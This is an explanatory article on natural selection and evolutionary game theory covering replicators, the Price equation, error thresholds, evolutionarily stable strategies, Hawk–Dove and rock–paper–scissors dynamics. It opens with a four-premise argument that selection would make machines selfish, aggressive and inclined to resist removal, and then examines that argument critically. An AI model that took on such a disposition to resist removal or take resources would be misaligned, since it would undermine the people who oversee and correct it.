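# Evolutionary game theory and natural selection among genes, memes and machines

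## Natural selection and replicators, defined without biology

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin developed the idea for plants and animals, but its logic doesn't require cells, sex or DNA. Biologists and philosophers have since applied it to molecules in a test tube, tunes, beliefs, computer programs and AI systems. Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics of a common special case, in which a variant's success depends on what the others around it do.

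A pessimistic argument starts from this generality. It has four premises:

1. Natural selection acts wherever things vary, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies.
2. Selection favours whatever spreads its own copies.
3. Things that selection has favoured in this way come to have competitive dispositions: stable tendencies to take resources from others, harm them or resist removal.
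4. Ideas ("memes", when treated as units that people copy) and machines vary, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies.

If all four premises hold, ideas and machines will tend to become selfish and aggressive, whatever their makers intended. (Biologists call genes "selfish" in a technical sense that involves no motives.) Some of the premises are more secure than others. The conditions for selection are largely a matter of definition, but whether ideas and machines meet them is a question of fact. The step from spreading copies to being competitive is a further claim about which traits win. To judge that claim, one needs to know what selection requires and what it produces.

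### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard modern statement of the requirements comes from *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), which reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. First, individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Second, individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. Third, parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so the descendants of prolific individuals tend to be prolific too. The population will change as long as all three principles hold. "Fitness" here means not strength or health but the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves, usually compared with the population average.

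Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance. A correlation between parent and offspring is enough, and it can arise through genes, the cytoplasm of the cell or culture. He also did not require scarcity. He judged competition for a resource in short supply "not integral to the argument", although Darwin had arrived at natural selection through Malthus's essay on overpopulation. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides sooner, its share of the population rises, although neither takes anything from the other. Darwin likewise described a plant at the edge of a desert as struggling against the drought, with no competitor involved.

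This bare kind of selection works in a test tube. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed an RNA-copying enzyme with the building blocks of RNA and a single template molecule. Copying mistakes occasionally produced mutants, and some of these multiplied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a substance that slows RNA synthesis. Without the substance, both the mutant and the original doubled every minute. With it, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. At these slower rates, one original molecule becomes about 1,000 in 41 minutes, while one resistant molecule becomes about 1.5 million, as long as the raw materials last. All three of Lewontin's principles hold, even though the winner has no disposition towards its rivals.

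The same generality means that selection can act on several levels at once, and in opposite directions. In one of Lewontin's examples, a mutant form of the fungus *Aspergillus*, a variant particle in the cytoplasm suppresses the normal particle when they share a cell, but fungi that carry only the variant die. Selection among particles favours the variant, selection among fungi favours the normal type, and the mixture persists. A claim about what selection favours therefore needs to specify the units being selected. Lewontin also warned that theories of selection on units other than the individual organism were plentiful but direct evidence for them was almost absent, and that warning still applies to writing about ideas and machines.

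### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

The British evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins focused on the thing being copied. In *The replicators*, the second chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he imagined a molecule in the early oceans that happened to act as a template for copies of itself. Copying errors produced several varieties, and three properties determined which became common. Longevity gives a molecule more time to be copied. Fecundity is the speed of copying. A type that copies itself hourly will soon outnumber one that does so weekly, even if the slower type lasts much longer. Copying fidelity is the probability that a copy matches the original. A type that errs once in a hundred copyings will outnumber an otherwise equal type that errs once in ten, because each faulty copy removes all its potential descendants from the line.

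Competition requires an extra assumption, which is scarcity. In Dawkins's account, one variety's gain became another's loss only when replicators had become so numerous that their building blocks ran short. He suggested that selection would then preserve any miscopying that made rivals less stable, and that some molecules may have broken up others and used the pieces. He noted that this struggle involved no feelings. He also described other results of the same pressure, such as a protective coat of protein, which may have been the start of the cell. Attacking rivals is one way to leave more copies under scarcity, but lasting longer, copying faster and copying more accurately work whether or not anything is scarce.

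Dawkins later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (*The Extended Phenotype*, 1982, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). Genes are the standard case. A vehicle is the body or system, such as a bacterium, an elephant or perhaps a beehive, that carries replicators and whose success decides how many copies they leave. In the interview *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* (2015), Dawkins said that both are units of selection, but in different senses, since the replicator becomes more or less numerous while the vehicle has the legs, wings and teeth.

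The philosopher David Hull drew a similar distinction in 1980 and preferred the word "interactor" to "vehicle". Godfrey-Smith (2000) explains in *The Replicator in Retrospect* that Hull was clearing up a dispute in which both sides were right about different things. Dawkins held that genes are the units of selection because only genes pass on their structure intact over many generations. Critics such as Stephen Jay Gould replied that selection acts directly only on whole organisms, not on genes. Hull defined a replicator as something that passes on its structure largely intact, and an interactor as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. When dark moths replace pale ones in sooty woods, the genes are the replicators and the moths are the interactors.

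Hull's term "interactor" also dropped some of the assumptions in Dawkins's "vehicle". Dawkins described vehicles as machines that their genes program and ride in, which fits an animal but little else. Some stretches of DNA spread because of their own chemical properties, so they are both replicators and interactors. Hull was also willing to count a whole asexual organism as a replicator, whereas Dawkins counted only its genome. The two agreed on the point that matters most here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, Dawkins also held that vehicles are the proximate targets of selection.

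The word "replicator" implies something that acts, and Godfrey-Smith thought this misleading enough to suggest that "replicatee" would often be the better word. He defines Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X played a causal part in producing Y that accounts for the similarity. A page on the glass of a photocopier and its copy meet this definition because, although the machine does the copying, the page is the reason the copy looks as it does. Lewontin had made the same complaint about genes, since proteins copy genes and genes cannot copy themselves. Calling something a replicator therefore describes how it came to resemble its predecessors and how later things may come to resemble it, not what it can do, let alone what it tends to do to others.

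### What universal Darwinism claims

In 1983 Dawkins published "Universal Darwinism", an essay whose title became the name of a position. In it he tried to explain adaptive complexity, meaning intricate structure, such as an eye, that suits its possessor to some way of living. Gary Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles* (1995), summarises his argument that cumulative selection of blind variations is the only explanation now available that could in principle account for such structure, and that if life exists elsewhere in the universe, we therefore have good reason to think it evolved by natural selection. Dawkins repeated the conjecture in his 2015 interview, predicting that any life elsewhere "will be Darwinian life".

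This inference starts from complex adaptation and concludes that selection must have produced it, whereas the pessimistic argument starts from the conditions for selection and predicts one particular kind of adaptation. Someone could therefore accept the entire 1983 essay without knowing whether the creatures on another planet are fierce.

Even the backward inference needs care outside biology. In the abstract of the Cambridge Philosophical Society's *Universal Darwinism* lecture, given nearly forty years after the essay, the lecturer accepts that adaptation always required some interplay of variation and selection at some point in the system's history. However, a neural network or a cultural group can also become adapted by rearranging itself, with no population of reproducing variants, and the lecturer concludes that universal Darwinism survives only if its key claims are understood loosely.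 In a 2008 *Guardian* article, excerpted in the blog post *Richard Dawkins warns about Universal Darwinism* (2014), Dawkins himself advised against dragging "some garbled version of natural selection" into every field of discourse and gave Social Darwinism as the worst example.

### The Price equation

A precise statement of what selection does came from George Price, an American who had worked as a chemist, a science journalist and a computer developer before he took up evolutionary theory in London. His equation concerns the average value of any measurable trait in a population. In words, the change in that average from parents to offspring is the sum of two quantities. One is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The other is the average difference between offspring and their parents, with each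 parent weighted by its fitness. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's trait value, z̄ is the population average, and Δz is how much an individual's offspring differ from it in that trait. Relative fitness is w, scaled so that its average is 1, and E means "average over all parents". The covariance is the selection term. The other, the transmission term, covers everything that happens to the trait in copying.

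In the derivation, each parent's offspring have the value z + Δz and make up a share of the next generation proportional to w, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives the change in the average, E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is by definition the covariance of w and z.

Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, and each A leaves 3 offspring while each B leaves 2. If the trait z is 1 for A and 0 for B, its average is the share of A.

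| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parents | 50% | 50% | |
| Offspring per parent | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Relative fitness w | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Share of offspring | 60% | 40% | |

The average of w times z is half of 1.2, or 0.6. Subtracting the original share, 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.1. If every copy has the same type as its original, Δz is always zero, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole rise from 50% to 60%.

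If one in ten of A's offspring come out as B by mistake, the selection term is still 0.1, because it depends only on how many offspring each type leaves. The transmission term is now −0.06, which is A's half of the population times its relative fitness of 1.2 times an average change of −0.1. Type A rises only to 54%. Over further generations it levels off at 70%, where miscopying removes as much of A in each generation as selection adds.

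The British statistician R. A. Fisher had found a special case in 1930, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives it by letting the trait be fitness. The covariance of fitness with fitness is its variance, so if copying is perfect, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Because variance is never negative, average fitness cannot fall under these conditions. In the example, the fitnesses of 3 and 2 have an average of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25, so average fitness should rise by 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, to 2.6. This matches the average for a population of 60% A and 40% B.

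Average fitness can fall when the theorem's conditions don't hold. With the 10% copying error, a population that consists entirely of A starts at an average fitness of 3, drops to 2.9 in one generation and settles at 2.7, although selection favours A throughout. Steven Frank's *The Price Equation Program* (2018) presents the theorem as describing only a partial change in fitness, which depends on the part of the variance in fitness that offspring inherit. Variance that comes from luck or surroundings does not raise fitness in the next generation. Harris's derivation also treats the fitness of each type as a fixed number. Under frequency dependence, where a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are, a variant can spread while everyone's fitness declines, including its own.

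Critics have called Price's equation empty because it is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms and so cannot predict anything. One group compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that. The equation defines selection in general, and a model of a particular case must show where the covariance comes from. Researchers have used it this way well outside biology. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* treats people as the "offspring" of whoever influenced their singing, takes the entropy of their songs as the trait, and separates the change due to some singers having more influence from the change due to learners altering what they heard.

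For the argument about competitiveness, the equation's most useful feature is that z can be any trait. Gardner's examples range from the size of an animal's antlers to its tendency towards altruism. Selection will increase aggression or generosity wherever that trait is associated with leaving more copies. Someone who claims that selection breeds competitors therefore has to show that competitiveness covaries positively with the number of copies left in the population in question.

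### How accurate copying has to be

Selection needs copies that resemble their originals, and the transmission term shows how poor copying can undo its work. The German chemist Manfred Eigen found in 1971 that for sequences of symbols, such as RNA, there is a definite limit. In the simplest version, which *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* sets out, one "master" sequence copies itself faster than all the others, and the others are equally slow. Suppose the master makes σ copies for every one that a rival makes, each symbol comes out right with probability q, and the sequence has N symbols. A copy is perfect only if every symbol is right, which has probability q multiplied by itself N times. Ignoring the rare mutants that change back by accident, the master sequence can hold its place only if

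σ × qᴺ > 1

This is the error threshold, and a version of it applies to the half-and-half population above. Type A outbreeds B by a factor of 1.5, so it can persist as long as fewer than one in three of its offspring are miscopied. Above that rate it disappears, even though it is still the fitter type.

For a sequence, the limit becomes a maximum length, equal to the logarithm of σ divided by the logarithm of 1/q. With a tenfold advantage and an error rate of 1% per symbol, the maximum is about 229 symbols. A hundredfold advantage only doubles it, to about 458, whereas cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises it to about 2,300. The maximum length therefore depends far more on accuracy than on superiority. Some mutations are harmless, and *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives a formula that allows for them. If half of all single changes make no difference,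 the maximum rises only from 229 symbols to about 459.

The limit creates a puzzle about the origin of life, known as Eigen's paradox. Early molecules had no enzymes to check their copying, so they had to be short. But they would have needed long sequences to make such enzymes, and they could not keep long sequences intact without the enzymes. *Hypercycle* describes this paradox and reports that in living organisms, genome length is roughly the inverse of the error rate per symbol.

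*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* notes that the threshold appears for some relations between sequence and fitness but not for others. Where it does, a population past the threshold loses its best sequence and drifts through the space of possible sequences. Below the threshold, a sequence whose mutants are nearly as fit as itself can beat one that copies faster but has much less fit mutants, because the first loses less to its mistakes. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments on evolving viruses that confirm it. It slightly complicates the premise that selection favours whatever spreads its own copies, since selection here favours a group of similar sequences.

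Copying can also be too accurate for evolution to continue. *Molecular evolution between chemistry and biology* describes both extremes. At a very high error rate, all sequences end up equally common, and at an error rate of zero, only the fittest of the existing types remains. In the population of A and B, perfect copying takes A from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%, and past 98% by the tenth generation. Once B has gone, there is no variance in fitness, the covariance is zero and evolution stops. Selection only sorts existing variants, so further evolution requires new ones, whether from copying errors, from the reshuffling of existing parts (as in sexual reproduction) or from someone who redesigns what is being copied between copies.

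Evolution depends on copying errors, yet selection among replicators favours accuracy. Dawkins raised this apparent paradox in 1976 and answered that nothing "wants" to evolve. Evolution happens because some mistakes occur despite accurate copying. Low error rates are not universal, however. The *Replication and Reproduction* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the immune system, where antibody-making cells have mechanisms that greatly increase mutation, until one of them happens to recognise an invader and multiplies.

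### Whether selection needs replicators at all

Lewontin required a correlation between parent and offspring, while Dawkins required copies. Which requirement we use determines how much of the world selection can act on. Dawkins thought organisms were too short-lived to be units of selection in his sense, because a sexual organism is a unique mixture of genes that breaks up in the next generation, and only the genes carry on. As late as 2015 he held that every level of selection "comes down to gene selection".

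Godfrey-Smith objects that copying is a special case. Selection can change a population whenever offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the parents' generation. In the Stanford entry's example, one parent has size 0.75 and leaves three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. Another has size 1 and leaves four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The two sets of offspring average 0.85 and 0.9, so the gap of 0.25 between the parents has shrunk to 0.05, a heritability of 0.2. Even with such poor copying, the population average rises from 0.875 to about 0.879. In Price's equation, selection adds about 0.018 and transmission subtracts about 0.014.

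The same entry uses this kind of case to suggest how the two views could be reconciled. Defenders of the replicator can reply that the example mixes selection with something like mutation, and that replicators show what selection would do on its own. Their critics describe actual populations, where other processes operate at the same time. On this reading, the two sides disagree more about terminology than about what happens.

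The other objections go further, because they concern where replicators came from. *Selection without replicators* (Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave, 2012) considers networks of molecules in which one catalyst helps to make a second, the second a third, and the third the first. The products are only roughly alike, and no molecule acts as a gene. Even so, networks that are more stable and capture more raw material will come to predominate. Wilkins and his co-authors regard this as ordinary Darwinian selection, and argue that denying it because there are no replicators would assume the point in dispute. In their view, the division into replicators and interactors is sufficient but not necessary for Darwinian evolution, and genes were one of the products of that evolution.

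Bourrat (2014), in *From survivors to replicators*, reached a similar conclusion with computer models of individuals that at first neither reproduce nor inherit anything. Types that last longer make up a growing share of the individuals that remain. This process alone is limited, because nothing replaces the individuals that vanish and the population shrinks. But when Bourrat introduced new variation by mutation, both reproduction and heredity evolved, and accurate replication came last. Dawkins had partly conceded the starting point in 1976, when he called the survival of the fittest a special case of the "survival of the stable".

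The question remains open for some borderline cases. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Capp and colleagues (2026) apply differential persistence to microbial communities and tumours, which keep their organisation over time but, as wholes, have no clear parents or offspring. They present it as a complement to Darwinian selection, not a rival cause.

Godfrey-Smith seems to be right that selection can occur without faithful copies, since the arithmetic of the two families is sound. Dawkins's emphasis on faithful copying still helps explain how adaptations build up, because a population that loses most of each gain in transmission will accumulate few adaptations. Godfrey-Smith later came to treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree.

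For ideas and machines, the weaker requirement makes the opening premise easier to satisfy. A belief that every listener garbles a little can still be under selection, as long as the garbled versions resemble their sources more than they resemble other beliefs. But the weaker requirement also makes the premise less informative. Whether one belief counts as a copy of another depends on how finely one describes them. For example, two tellings of a joke can have the same punchline but different wording. Godfrey-Smith doubted that many important parts of culture are replicators in any strict sense, because the causes that make them recur are so scattered. Under the weaker requirement, the things under selection also include RNA in a flask, clusters of catalysts and the songs of young birds, most of which lack the kind of dispositions that the pessimistic argument predicts.

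## Evolutionarily stable strategies and the Hawk–Dove game

Price's equation does not specify which traits are associated with leaving more copies. Whether aggression is one of them depends on the other individuals in the population. A readiness to fight does well among individuals that give way and badly among those that fight back, so its fitness changes as it spreads. This frequency dependence led biologists to use game theory.

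An early case concerned sex ratios rather than fighting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), R. A. Fisher asked in 1930 why many mammals have about as many males as females, even in species such as the northern elephant seal, in which most males never mate. Every pup has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation leave as many offspring in total as the females. The scarcer sex therefore leaves more offspring per head, and parents who produce more of it have more grandchildren. This advantage disappears only when the sexes are equally common.

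John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised game theory to analyse conflicts between people. Its players reason about what their opponents will do, and payoffs measure utility, or how much a player values each outcome. The British biologist John Maynard Smith recalled in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989) that applying this theory to animals seemed odd at first, since animals are not the rational players it assumes. The evolutionary version does not require players to reason. A strategy is a rule of behaviour that an individual inherits, and a payoff is a change in fitness. Individuals meet at random and play their strategies, and those with higher payoffs become more common. Sigmund points out in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (2011) that strategies can spread through inheritance or social learning.

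### Why animals fight with restraint

In many species of snake, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees before they can fight. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, found these cases puzzling. The winner of a fight gains mates or territory, so one might expect selection to produce the most effective weapons and fights to the death.

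Biologists at the time usually answered that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and George Price, who devised the Price equation, objected that this explanation relies on selection between groups, which they thought effective only in special circumstances. They asked instead whether restraint could benefit the individual that shows it.

To find out, they simulated contests in which two animals move in turn. At each move an animal can use a conventional tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat. Each dangerous move has a one in ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning is worth 60 points, a serious injury costs 100, a scratch costs 2, and a short contest earns an uninjured animal up to 20 for the time and energy it saves. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

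- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and flees as soon as its opponent does.
- Hawk uses nothing else, and stops only when it is badly hurt or its opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks opponents that fight conventionally, but backs down from those that persist in fighting back.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless its opponent attacks, and then replies in kind.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, but occasionally tries a dangerous move and keeps attacking if the opponent does not hit back.

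They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. Each row of the table gives the average payoffs of the five strategies against one type of opponent.

| | Mouse | Hawk | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Against Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Against Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Against Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
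| Against Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

In a population of Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Hawk, so only the "Against Hawk" row matters. A Hawk averages −19.5 in that row, while a Mouse averages 19.5 by running away unhurt, so Mice would increase and Hawks would decline. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy does better than Retaliator's 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price expected such a population to end up mostly as Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators. Retaliation lowers the payoff from attacking, and an animal that retreats uninjured can try again for a mate later.

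Restraint lasts in this model because a Retaliator will escalate if its opponent does, and Maynard Smith and Price concluded that a stable strategy has to include such a response. Their result also depends on the probabilities and payoffs they chose. If a dangerous move caused injury nine times out of ten instead of one in ten, striking first would usually decide the fight and Hawk would be stable. Hawk would also be stable if retreating reduced reproductive success as much as a serious injury, as it might in a species whose males depend on a single fight for all their reproduction.

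### The definition of an ESS

Maynard Smith and Price called the kind of strategy they were looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define it in a sentence: if all members of a population adopt it, no mutant strategy can do better. The 1973 paper has a more exact definition, which also deals with ties. Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff to strategy I when it plays against J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

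1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant meets almost only players of strategy I, so selection at first depends on how well each strategy does against I. If the two do equally well, selection does not hold the mutant back, and it may become more common by chance. Mutants then begin to meet one another, and I can resist them only if it does better against a mutant than another mutant does.

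Retaliator narrowly fails this test, although Maynard Smith and Price call it an ESS. Mouse and Retaliator each average 29.0 points against both Mouse and Retaliator, so Mice can accumulate by chance among Retaliators. Prober-Retaliator scores 2.1 points less than Retaliator against a Retaliator but 27.7 more against a Mouse, so it does better than Retaliator once Mice exceed about 7% of the population.

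Every ESS is also a Nash equilibrium, the central concept of classical game theory, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Some Nash equilibria, however, are not ESSs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players get 2 each if both choose S₁, and otherwise get 1 each. If everyone plays S₂, a player who switches alone still gets 1, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But S₂ is not an ESS, because S₁ players get 2 each when they meet, so S₁ spreads.

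### Hawk–Dove with numbers

The Hawk–Dove game reduces the simulation to two strategies. Two animals contest a prize. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a Dove retreats if its opponent attacks. Suppose the prize adds 2 units of fitness and an injury subtracts 4. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, for an average of −1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the prize and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves share the prize.

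| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (2 − 4)/2 = −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 2/2 = 1 |

Neither strategy is evolutionarily stable on its own. A rare Hawk among Doves gets 2 while the Doves get 1, and a rare Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks get −1.

The stable mixture is the one in which both do equally well. If a share p of the population are Hawks, a Hawk's average payoff is −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 − 3p, and a Dove's is 1 − p. These are equal when p is one half. For any prize V and injury cost C, with V smaller than C, the same calculation gives

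p = V/C

This share can come about in two ways. Half the individuals may always play Hawk and the other half always Dove, or every individual may play Hawk half the time. The second case is a "mixed" strategy. Every strategy gets 0.5 against it, so it meets the definition of an ESS only through the rule for ties. Suppose a mutant plays Hawk with probability q. The mixed strategy earns 1.5 − 2q against the mutant, while the mutant earns 1 − 2q² against another mutant. The difference is 2(q − ½)², which is positive for every q except ½.

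The average payoff is 0.5 in the stable population, whereas it would be 1 in a population of Doves. Contestants win prizes worth an average of 1 each in both cases, but when half of them are Hawks, a quarter of contests are fights between two Hawks, and the resulting injuries reduce the average payoff by 0.5. All the Doves would do better without Hawks, but any Hawk that appears among them does better than they do. *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a review of Maynard Smith's 1982 book in the London Review of Books, also makes the general point that the ESS need not be the best strategy for the species.

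If an injury reduces an animal's payoff by 20 instead of 4, the stable share of Hawks falls to 10%, and only one contest in a hundred is a fight. The average payoff rises to 0.9. More dangerous weapons leave this population better off because the drop in fights more than makes up for the greater harm in each one.

If the prize exceeds the cost of injury, Hawks take over completely. With a prize of 6 and an injury cost of 4, two Hawks average 1 each, a Hawk meeting a Dove gets 6 while the Dove gets 0, and two Doves get 3 each. Hawk is the better strategy against either opponent, so Hawks replace Doves and the average payoff falls from 3 to 1.

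Contestants may also differ in some visible way, such as which arrived first. Maynard Smith notes that it is then evolutionarily stable for the difference to settle the contest without a fight. Suppose, with the same prize of 2 and cost of 4, that every animal plays Hawk when it owns the territory and Dove when it is the intruder. Every owner would fight if challenged, but intruders leave, so no fights take place. If each animal is the owner half the time, it averages 1. A mutant that always plays Hawk or always plays Dove averages only 0.5 against this population.

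Competition can also be wasteful without violence. Maynard Smith and Price considered contests in which animals cannot injure each other and the one prepared to wait longer wins. No fixed waiting time is stable, since a mutant that waits slightly longer would win every contest. The ESS is to choose a time at random, from a distribution in which long waits are rarer than short ones and the average loss an animal will accept equals the value of the prize. Every waiting time then has an expected payoff of zero, the same as giving up at once. On average, the two contestants together lose as much by waiting as the prize is worth, so they do worse than in the Hawk–Dove game.

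### The replicator equation

An ESS describes a population that has stopped changing. Taylor and Jonker (1978) supplied an equation for how a population gets there:

dx/dt = x(W − W̄)

Here x is the share of the population that uses some strategy, W is the fitness of that strategy and W̄ is the average fitness. The share grows if the strategy's fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. Its growth also depends on its present size, since there have to be individuals with that strategy to copy. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later named this the replicator equation, after Dawkins's term "replicator".

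When generations are separate, a strategy's share in the next generation is its current share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 2 and injury reduces fitness by 4. If every individual has a fitness of 1 before any contest and 10% are Hawks, then Hawks have a fitness of 1 + 1.7 = 2.7, Doves have 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the average is 1.98. The share of Hawks in the next generation is 10% × 2.7/1.98, or 13.6%.

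| Generation | Hawks | Average payoff from contests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 18.0% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 22.9% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 32.7% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 46.8% | 0.56 |

If a population starts with 90% Hawks, their share falls towards one half, to 71% and then 62%, so selection in this game can reduce aggression as well as increase it.

In the continuous version, the share of Hawks, p, changes at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero when none, half or all of the population are Hawks. The population rests at the two extremes only because selection cannot spread a strategy that nobody uses, and a few mutants are enough to move it away. When half are Hawks, the population returns to that mix after a disturbance. Taylor and Jonker proved that under continuous change an ESS is stable in this sense, except in certain degenerate cases. They also gave an example of a stable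 resting point that is not an ESS. With separate generations, the population may overshoot the ESS and fail to settle.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equation also follows from imitation, without any reproduction. Suppose each person compares their last payoff with that of someone chosen at random, and switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to how much better it did. This rule leads to the same equation.

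### When selection lowers everyone's fitness

The version of Hawk–Dove in which the prize exceeds the cost is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting against a cooperator pays most (here 6), mutual cooperation pays less (3), mutual defection less again (1), and cooperating with a defector pays least (0). In the one-shot game, in which the players meet once and never again, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. (Repeated meetings and kinship can change this.)

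Starting with one defector in ten, and taking the payoffs as the whole of fitness, the rule for separate generations gives the following.

| Generation | Defectors | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.98 |
| 1 | 18% | 2.93 |
| 2 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.49 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.01 |
| 5 | 87% | 1.49 |
| 6 | 97% | 1.14 |

Defectors have higher fitness than cooperators in every generation, so selection keeps increasing their share. But each increase leaves fewer cooperators to exploit. A defector's fitness drops from 5.5 at the start to about 1 at the end, below the 3 that everyone would have in a population of cooperators.

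This fall in average fitness is consistent with Fisher's theorem that selection raises average fitness, because the theorem holds the fitness of each type fixed. With fitnesses fixed, the larger share of defectors in the first generation would raise the average by 0.237, exactly as the theorem requires. But both types now meet more defectors and become less fit, which lowers the average by 0.285. The average therefore falls by 0.048, from 2.980 to 2.932.

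### Games without a winner

In rock–paper–scissors, each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. None of the three pure strategies is an ESS, because each can be invaded by the one that beats it. The only other candidate is to play each a third of the time. But this mixture scores 0 against Rock, the same as Rock scores against itself, so it fails the rule for ties and the game has no ESS. Under the replicator equation, the three strategies' shares of the population rise and fall in turn, and none takes over permanently.

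Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found such a cycle in side-blotched lizards in California. Their 1996 report, which Hilbe (2025) reproduces in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*, covers males on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. Males with orange throats are very aggressive and defend large territories. Blue-throated males are less aggressive and defend smaller ones. Yellow-throated males look like receptive females, hold no territory and sneak matings in other males' territories. Sinervo and Lively marked the lizards, mapped their home ranges and estimated each male's success from the females within his range.

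Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992 and yellow in 1993 and 1994, and by 1995 blue was common again. The effects of neighbours fitted this order. For each orange neighbour in 1992, a blue male lost exclusive access to 0.11 females and a yellow male gained exclusive access to 0.23. Blue males gained from having yellow neighbours. An orange male could take females from blue males, but according to The New York Times (2026), males that guarded as many as six females over a wide area struggled to keep out intruders. Orange males, the most aggressive type, did well only while there were few yellow sneakers.

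Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, fitted the replicator equation to about 25 years of counts and to counts from three populations that researchers had started with different mixtures of colours. They confirmed the three-way pattern and found cycles of four to five years. However, they also found that whichever colour is common does worst, whereas in rock-paper-scissors like against like is a draw. This disadvantage draws the population towards a stable mixture of colours.

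Their model assumed that three gene variants produce the three colours. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two variants. All 44 orange males in their sample had two copies of one variant, while 42 of 45 blue males and 16 of 20 yellow males had at least one copy of the other. Corl and colleagues propose that males with the second variant turn blue if they win a territory and yellow if they do not. In their simulations, the two-variant system often lasted longer. In populations of 100 lizards, the three-variant system lost a variant within 1,000 generations in 91% of trials, compared with 3% for a two-variant system in which 40% of the males that could be either colour turned yellow.

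In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale set up a similar game with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces a toxin and is immune to it, one is sensitive to the toxin, and one is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because the mutation that gives resistance also makes it harder to absorb nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the producer, because making the toxin slows the producer's growth.

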